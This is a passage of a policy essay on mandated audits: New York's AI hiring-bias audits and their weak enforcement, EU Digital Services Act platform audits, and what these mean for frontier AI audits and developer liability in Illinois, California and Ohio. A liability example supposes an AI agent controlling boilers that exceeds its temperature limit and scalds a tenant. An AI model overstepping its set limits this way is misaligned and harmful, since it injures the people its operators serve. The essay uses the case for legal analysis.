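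An employer with no visible notice might not use such a tool, or might send its notices by email, which the law allows. It might also not know about the law, or be hiding an audit it disliked. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that show they comply but not those that break the law. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

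The audits that employers did publish were very favourable, with only 9 of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fell below 0.8, and some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The tools in the published audits may still have been as fair as reported.

Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad result. A low ratio could help someone suing for discrimination, and such a case can cost far more than the city's penalties, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. The researchers knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, but they couldn't establish why. Their data can't prove that employers generally concealed bad audits.

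Published figures can also mislead. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) analysed 44 reports, all they could find by early November 2024, and warned that missing demographic data could hide ratios below 0.8. In the example above, if 20 of the rejected Black women had left the race question blank, the auditor would count 36 successes among 80 candidates, and the ratio would rise from 0.72 to 0.90 with no change in the tool. The city's rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and auditors omitted 20% of the ratios in the *Null Compliance* study's reports for this reason.

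Some of these weaknesses come from how the law defines the auditor's job. Most employers rent their software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the model or its training data, and the law places no duties on the vendor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor largely free to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

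### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. A rejected candidate rarely knows that software played a part. The city also made it hard to complain. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

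The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers posted the results. All 32 companies had come from lists of employers known to have published an audit, so the review missed every employer that had published nothing, and the worst offenders are likely to be among them.

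The department was badly prepared for the job. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department had an arrangement for technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation but hardly used it.

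The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to fix the handling of complaints, review audits more thoroughly and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. It refused to research why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violators without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller found. The Comptroller concluded that the law lets the department investigate on its own initiative, though Wright and colleagues had thought it did not.

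The department has since become larger and more aggressive. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), its new commissioner reported in May that it could employ up to 561 people, more than ever before. He listed cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchises and a used-car dealer, but none under Local Law 144. By October the city's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. Lawyers evidently expect more enforcement, although such warnings also help them attract clients.

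Connecticut's legislators drew on the New York law but left out its central requirement. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell people when a tool substantially influences an employment decision, but they won't need a bias audit (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Courts may still consider an employer's own bias testing in a discrimination suit against it.

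### Europe's audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The same companies must give vetted researchers access to data. The European Commission designates them publicly, so outsiders know which companies to expect a report from.

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must assess compliance with "a reasonable level of assurance". Accountants use that phrase for a full audit rather than a lighter review. The opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If it isn't positive, the auditor must recommend specific fixes, and the platform must either carry them out or explain why it won't.

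Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. The reports ran from 109 to 350 pages, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes*. Every platform's report except Wikipedia's contained a negative conclusion on at least one duty. In the second round, in late 2025, 19 platforms received a negative opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

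These results look worse than they are because a single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) counted opinions on individual duties instead. The positive share rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, and the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. At 6%, an auditor who checked 50 duties would still find three failures on average.

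The decline in negative opinions probably reflects some real repairs. The key to Google Play's audit (Google, 2025) has a separate category for partial breaches that the company later corrected. But KPMG audits platforms itself, and the percentages can't show how much of the change came from better conduct rather than gentler auditors or better paperwork.

### Can readers compare one audit with another?

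Article 26(2) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users declare that a post contains advertising. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors checked this at eight platforms popular with influencers. The auditors rated all eight "positive", meaning compliant, although they apparently understood the duty differently and varied in how rigorously they tested it.

Platforms have also shaped the tests they are audited against. Deloitte found that platforms had interpreted the act's terms differently, and DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some reports disclose compliance benchmarks the platforms had defined themselves. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the reports of 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified what platforms disclose about themselves. These problems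 are a bad sign for audits of harder questions, since counting the content a platform removed ought to be easier than judging whether the platform harms democracy.

The hardest duties, in Articles 34 and 35, require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round audit reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedure. They confirmed that a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to some countermeasure.

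A platform must assess risks before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out these assessments. None of these recommendations identified a launch that lacked a required assessment.

Auditors were understandably cautious because nobody had set benchmarks for these duties. But the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, also advised auditors in many cases to give no conclusion on a duty the Commission was already investigating. It argued that the Commission might hold evidence the auditor hadn't seen. So AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no opinion on their systemic-risk duties in the first round. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted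 them.

### The auditor that X replaced

X, formerly Twitter, was the exception because its first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave conclusions even though the Commission was investigating the company. FTI was also the only auditor to give a negative opinion on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, moderation and advertising contributed to these risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but didn't produce it.

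X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It cited the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round of audits, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation.

Of the 19 platforms in the first round of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X received a harsh report, rejected it and hired a firm that could be expected to say less, and nothing in the law prevented this. X's motive isn't on record, and there can be good reasons to change auditors.

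The Commission has made some use of the audits. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators studied them alongside the platforms' own risk assessments to identify common risks across the EU. The audits' link to punishment is weaker. The Commission had been investigating the breaches behind its December 2025 fine on X since 2023, before any platform had published an audit. When it announced the fine, it had still not decided whether X had broken the systemic-risk rules, although FTI had criticised X's compliance with them a year earlier.

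### Do audits give false assurance?

Critics of compulsory audits argue that a weak audit can be worse than none. A company with a clean report can dismiss questions from customers and its own staff, and a regulator may turn its attention elsewhere. This harm requires that the report be more favorable than the facts and that someone believe it. The invented pollution readings in Gujarat clearly met the first condition.

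In New York, the audits probably did not mislead job seekers much, because hardly any of them could have found one. Students trained to look for the audits clicked through an average of 17 or more pages per employer and often found none. City officials are a better example of people who were misled. After the Comptroller's review, the department still maintained that there was no evidence of widespread violations. It could not have known whether violations were widespread, because its own inspection had missed most of the problems it could have found and its complaints system had lost most of the test calls.

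Nearly all the overall audit opinions in Europe were negative, so they are unlikely to have reassured anyone. The favourable opinions on systemic risk are the ones that could give false assurance, because a platform can truthfully announce that an independent auditor approved its risk assessment when the auditor mainly checked that the process existed on paper. Withholding an opinion is less misleading than giving a favourable one, though no more useful. There is no good evidence that the Commission relied on the favourable opinions, and it continued to investigate several of the platforms.

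Without Article 37, the public would probably not have learned that X couldn't produce a risk assessment it claimed to have. New York's law has made public some figures that employers would otherwise have kept private, but nobody can tell whether it has reduced discrimination. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city. That could have helped or hurt candidates, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure the bias of the human recruiters who took over.

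The evidence supports a narrower criticism, that audits mislead when a "positive" conclusion can mean either that a company manages a risk well or that it has a document about the risk. Legislators could require auditors to state beside each conclusion whether they tested results or only read policies, which would cost almost nothing.

### What carries over to frontier developers

Much of what went wrong in New York had little to do with whether outside auditors can find problems. The table lists the causes separately and shows which could recur under the Illinois law.

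| What went wrong | Kind of failure | Could it happen in Illinois? |
|---|---|---|
| New York employers judged for themselves whether the law covered them | Scope | Much less likely, because numerical thresholds decide who is covered |
| New York auditors calculated one narrow measure, usually without seeing the model | Definition | Partly, because developers control their own models but the audit need not test them |
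| European platforms set benchmarks for their own risk management | Definition | Yes, because developers write their own frameworks |
| New York officials lacked expertise and waited for complaints | Enforcement | Partly, because the state will receive every report but need not re-check any |
| X replaced a critical auditor | The audit arrangement itself | Yes, because the developer hires its auditor |
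| European auditors withheld opinions during investigations | The audit arrangement itself | Less likely, because the report must state whether the developer substantially complied |

Null compliance should be a much smaller problem for frontier developers. New York has many thousands of employers, and whether the law covers one of them depends on how much weight its recruiters give a score. Very few companies can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most are well known. If one were missing from the list of filers that Illinois will publish, journalists would soon notice. A developer could still escape attention by training a very large model in secret or disputing its compute figure. Illinois could reduce this risk by also publishing a list of companies it believes are covered, as the Commission does for platforms.

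Enforcement also takes less work when there are few developers. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations by re-examining only 32 companies. If ten developers each filed a report in Illinois as long as the longest first-round platform audit, officials would have 3,500 pages to read. One person reading 50 pages a day could finish in 70 working days. Checking the evidence behind those pages would take more people and more technical skill, but the state could examine every company without waiting for a complaint. New York's experience suggests that legislators should fund those staff when they pass the law, not after an auditor finds enforcement inadequate.

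Having few auditors makes other problems worse. Three firms did nearly all of Europe's first audits and belonged to the same coalition, so its advice on withholding opinions quickly became normal practice. The market for frontier AI audits will probably be at least as concentrated. By December 2025, after two rounds of audits, the Commission had not formally addressed whether auditors may withhold an opinion in this way. Illinois's wording appears to require auditors to reach a conclusion, but an auditor may well ask to be excused when the developer is under investigation. The attorney general could settle the question before the first audits begin.

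A ban on changing auditors would stop developers from replacing a critical one, as X did, but it would also force them to keep incompetent ones. Disclosure would at least make an opportunistic switch harder to hide, and AI developers could follow the rule for companies listed in the United States. When such a company changes its accountants, it must report any recent disagreements with the old firm, which then states in a published letter whether it agrees with the report.

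## Whether an audit should protect a developer in court

When someone sues a developer over an injury, a favourable audit report can help the defence. A court could ignore the report, weigh it with the other evidence, or presume from it that the developer was careful. California considered even stronger protection in 2025, but its 2026 law only establishes that an audit is relevant. An Ohio bill would give developers much more protection.

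### One injury under three rules

Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person or company would take in the same situation. The person suing normally has to prove that the defendant was probably careless and that the carelessness probably caused the injury. Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the court assumes the defendant was careful until the other side produces evidence to the contrary.

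Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to control the boilers in a block of flats. One night the agent exceeds its temperature limit, and the water scalds a tenant. Her medical bills and lost wages come to $300,000, and she sues the developer. Four months earlier, an outside auditor had reported that the developer's safety testing met a published standard.

If the court ignores the audit, the tenant must prove carelessness and the developer must respond with its own records and witnesses. Her lawyers obtain internal messages showing that the agent broke its temperature limit in 3 of 1,000 trials and that managers released it without fixing the problem. The jury decides whether a reasonable company would have done the same.

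If the audit counts as evidence, the jury also hears about the report. If the plaintiff's lawyer asks the auditor what he examined and he admits that he never saw the boiler trials, the jury will probably give his audit little weight. If he had studied those trials and had good reasons for thinking the agent safe, his evidence might win the case for the developer.

If the audit creates a presumption of reasonable care, the internal messages would probably be enough to overcome it. But the developer may have kept no record of the trials, and then the tenant could show only that the agent failed and the water burned her. A jury might otherwise infer carelessness from the failure itself, but the presumption could make her lose before a jury considers the question. A presumption therefore matters most when there is little evidence, and the developer usually holds most of the evidence.

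### How California's bill changed

The March 2025 version of SB 813 went further than a presumption. A defendant could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a state-designated private body had certified the AI system, unless the claim alleged intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called this "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer.

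Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' association, opposed the defence. It argued that a company with a meaningful certificate didn't need a special rule, because courts can already consider whether a company followed a sound industry standard. It also argued that an injured person shouldn't lose her claim because a certifier's standards were poor. Lawyers who bring injury claims have a financial interest in them, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. Three advocacy groups also objected that the bill would protect developers that recklessly cut corners.

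Senator McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that covered only developers, and the committee approved the bill 10 to 0 in April 2025. A claimant could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption", as quoted in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This could mean that any solid contrary evidence would have been enough, or that the claimant would first have had to convince the judge. According to the analysis, the presumption could also make trials more complex, at about $10,500 in staff costs for each day in court. The Appropriations Committee held the bill on May 23, according to Plural Policy, a legislative tracking service.

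When the bill moved again in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption. The Senate floor analysis from that month doesn't explain why, but it quotes TechNet, the industry group, complaining that the bill "lacks clear incentives". TechNet had also opposed the version with immunity, so the lack of incentives was probably not its main objection.

A clause on the use of audits in court appeared in July, in nearly its final form. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists it among several amendments that McNerney accepted in response to "stakeholder feedback", but doesn't name the stakeholders. Other amendments on the list favoured accountants, including one that reserved a seat for an accountant on the commission planned at the time. The accounting profession may therefore have asked for the clause too, but this is a guess.

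Under the enacted text in GovBuddy, "the fact that an audit has been performed" under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. The clause doesn't mention what the auditor found, so a developer could apparently cite an audit that went badly, although the claimant would then want the jury to see the findings. If Consumer Attorneys was right about existing law, the clause mostly confirms what courts could already do.

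### Why reward a developer for an audit

Where audits are voluntary, a developer that hires an auditor takes a legal risk that competitors without one avoid. If the auditor in the boiler example had criticised the temperature tests and the developer had delayed the repair, the audit report would have been the best evidence for the tenant's lawyers. New York employers had a similar reason to hide unfavourable bias audits. A presumption in the developer's favour gives it a legal benefit in return for accepting an outside audit.

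Protection would also make the law more predictable. A developer can't know what a jury will consider reasonable for a new technology, but a certifier can tell the developer before release which tests to run. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, supported the 2025 bill partly because the bill offered a predictable framework without heavy regulation. The foundation also warned legislators against deciding too early who certifies that a company is acting in good faith.

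Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, presented the bill's January 2026 version as a way to combine "legal risk mitigation" with business incentives. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Fathom also hoped to become a certifier. It told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify. A legal shield would have brought customers to those few organisations.

The case for rewarding audits with legal protection is much weaker where audits are compulsory. Large developers in Illinois will have to hire an auditor whether or not the report helps them in court. The Judiciary Committee's analysis also suggested that certification might attract developers even without this protection, because customers and government buyers would trust a certified product more.

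### How protection could weaken safety

In the boiler example, a repair might cost the developer $1 million and prevent five similar injuries, each causing $300,000 in losses. If all five tenants would win in court, the repair would save the developer $1.5 million in damages. If a presumption meant that only one claim in three succeeded, the repair would save $500,000 on average, so the developer would have no financial reason to make it, although the tenants' losses would still be $1.5 million.

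A legal shield would also make lenient certifiers more valuable to developers. The Judiciary Committee's analysis warned of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers lower their standards to attract clients. Under the 2025 bill, a certifier that approved a dangerous system might lose its designation but faced no other penalty. The injured person, who had no say in choosing the certifier, would bear the losses from its mistake.

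Treating the audit as ordinary evidence avoids much of this problem. A jury can give less weight to a two-day review of company policies than to three months of testing, so a developer gains more from a thorough audit. Under a presumption, both could have the same legal effect if each led to a valid certificate. But juries may struggle to tell a good technical audit from a bad one, and both sides will have to pay experts to explain the difference.

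### Will voluntary audits become compulsory in practice?

The Business Software Alliance complained in August 2026 that California's wording could put "substantial practical pressure" on companies to buy audits defensively. If a jury can hear that one company had an audit, a lawyer may ask why another company did not. The association wanted the law to say that nobody could establish negligence just by showing that a company had no audit, chose not to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) or failed to follow an identified standard.

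The final act gives the association only part of this protection. It doesn't create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard", but it has no rule on how courts should treat a company that never had an audit. Legislators could easily add the missing protection while still letting a claimant use the lack of an audit alongside other evidence of carelessness.

The pressure to get an audit is not obviously harmful. A company that gets one because it fears a jury's questions has the kind of incentive Fathom wanted, and injured people keep their right to sue. The cost would matter more for a small company with a low-risk product, and the clause covers such companies because it applies to anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI, not only to frontier developers.

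The association's complaint about "identified" standards is stronger. The July text referred to standards that the planned commission would publish. Legislators then removed the commission and changed "published" to "identified". They didn't specify who identifies a standard or how a court should decide whether a standard fits the case. California's Government Operations Agency could reduce the confusion by publishing a list of standards with its criteria for IVOs.

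### Ohio and Illinois

Ohio's House Bill 628, introduced in December 2025, would create a stronger presumption than California's bill ever proposed. The presumption would apply if a licensed IVO had verified the AI system for the type of risk that caused the injury, according to *H.B. 628* (Maisva, 2026), an analysis for Ohio legislators. A cybersecurity certificate would therefore not help the developer in the boiler case. This limit is sensible, and California's version lacked it.

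To overcome the Ohio presumption, the tenant would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than usual. She would have to prove that the defendant misled the IVO, withheld required information, ignored a repair the IVO had ordered, broke a promise or condition tied to the verification, or acted intentionally, wilfully or recklessly. She would then have to show that this conduct caused her burns.

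If the developer had hidden its three failed trials from the IVO, she might succeed. If it had disclosed them and the IVO had carelessly approved the agent anyway, she would probably lose, even if a jury would have thought the release unreasonable. The bill would encourage developers to be honest with their evaluators, but it would often leave victims uncompensated when evaluators make mistakes. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expected the presumption to affect very few cases at first. A House committee held hearings on the bill in March 2026, and Fathom testified in favour.

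Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, offered developers a legal shield without requiring an audit. Cutinello, a journalist at the Daily Line, described the bill as an OpenAI initiative. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for certain catastrophes unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. It would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on the model, and follow the protocol before release. The protocol would have to describe "whether and how" the developer used third parties, so a developer could state that it used none.

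Under the bill, developers that had a similar protocol could also qualify in two other ways. They could agree to follow the safety requirements in the EU's Code of Practice, which include outside testing, with exceptions, or they could let a federal agency test their models. The agency would not have to find the models safe for a developer to qualify.

The shield covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage, through weapons of mass destruction or a model's largely unsupervised conduct. A careless developer could therefore have been sued if 99 people were seriously injured but not if 100 were. This would have weakened developers' incentive to prevent the largest harms, which call for the most care.

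In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) reported that Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness when a company does something highly dangerous.

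Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (WIRED, quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill*, 2026). A question about a general exemption would probably attract more opposition than one that explained SB3444's conditions. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*). The legislature passed the compulsory audit law the same month.

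Like that audit law, New York's RAISE Act expressly gives private parties no right to sue over violations, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An injured person would have to sue under other law, such as negligence. Her lawyers could look for evidence in the summaries of audit findings that Illinois developers must publish.

### Should a careless evaluator pay?

Someone harmed by an audited system might want to sue the auditor as well as the developer. California trade groups that opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, the auditor registry bill, wanted auditors to face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. The federal FRONTIER bill, by contrast, would protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes.

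Courts have been cautious about letting outsiders sue financial auditors. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on an audited balance sheet from a company that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court refused to let the lender sue the auditors for negligence, partly because one mistake could expose accountants to unlimited claims from strangers. California's Supreme Court also limited such claims in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), but still allowed claims by people the auditor specifically intended to influence.

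Those cases were about lost money, and courts may treat physical injuries differently. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in new shoes that had the magazine's seal of approval. An AI evaluator whose report reassures the public might face a similar claim. The claim would be harder to bring if the evaluator reported only on the developer's paperwork and did not judge the product's safety.

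The threat of a lawsuit gives an evaluator a reason to work carefully, and research suggests that it helps keep financial auditors honest even when the client pays them. But the damages from an AI catastrophe could be far larger than an evaluator's fee. If an audit earns $400,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $1 billion judgment against the evaluator, the expected cost is $1 million. Few small laboratories could buy insurance for that amount, so they would leave the market or do only narrow tests. Large professional firms would find it easier to stay, which would concentrate the market further.

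A $10 million limit on the evaluator's liability would cut the expected cost in this example to $10,000. Legislators could require evaluators to carry insurance up to the limit and remove the limit for fraud or recklessness. An insurer would have a reason to check the evaluator's methods before covering the evaluator. This approach seems better than the FRONTIER bill's near-immunity.

A limit on evaluators' liability would cost victims little if they could still recover the rest of their damages from the developer. If the audit also protected the developer, a person with a $50 million injury might get $10 million from the evaluator and nothing from the developer. A legislature that limits evaluators' liability therefore has a strong reason not to let their audits protect developers.
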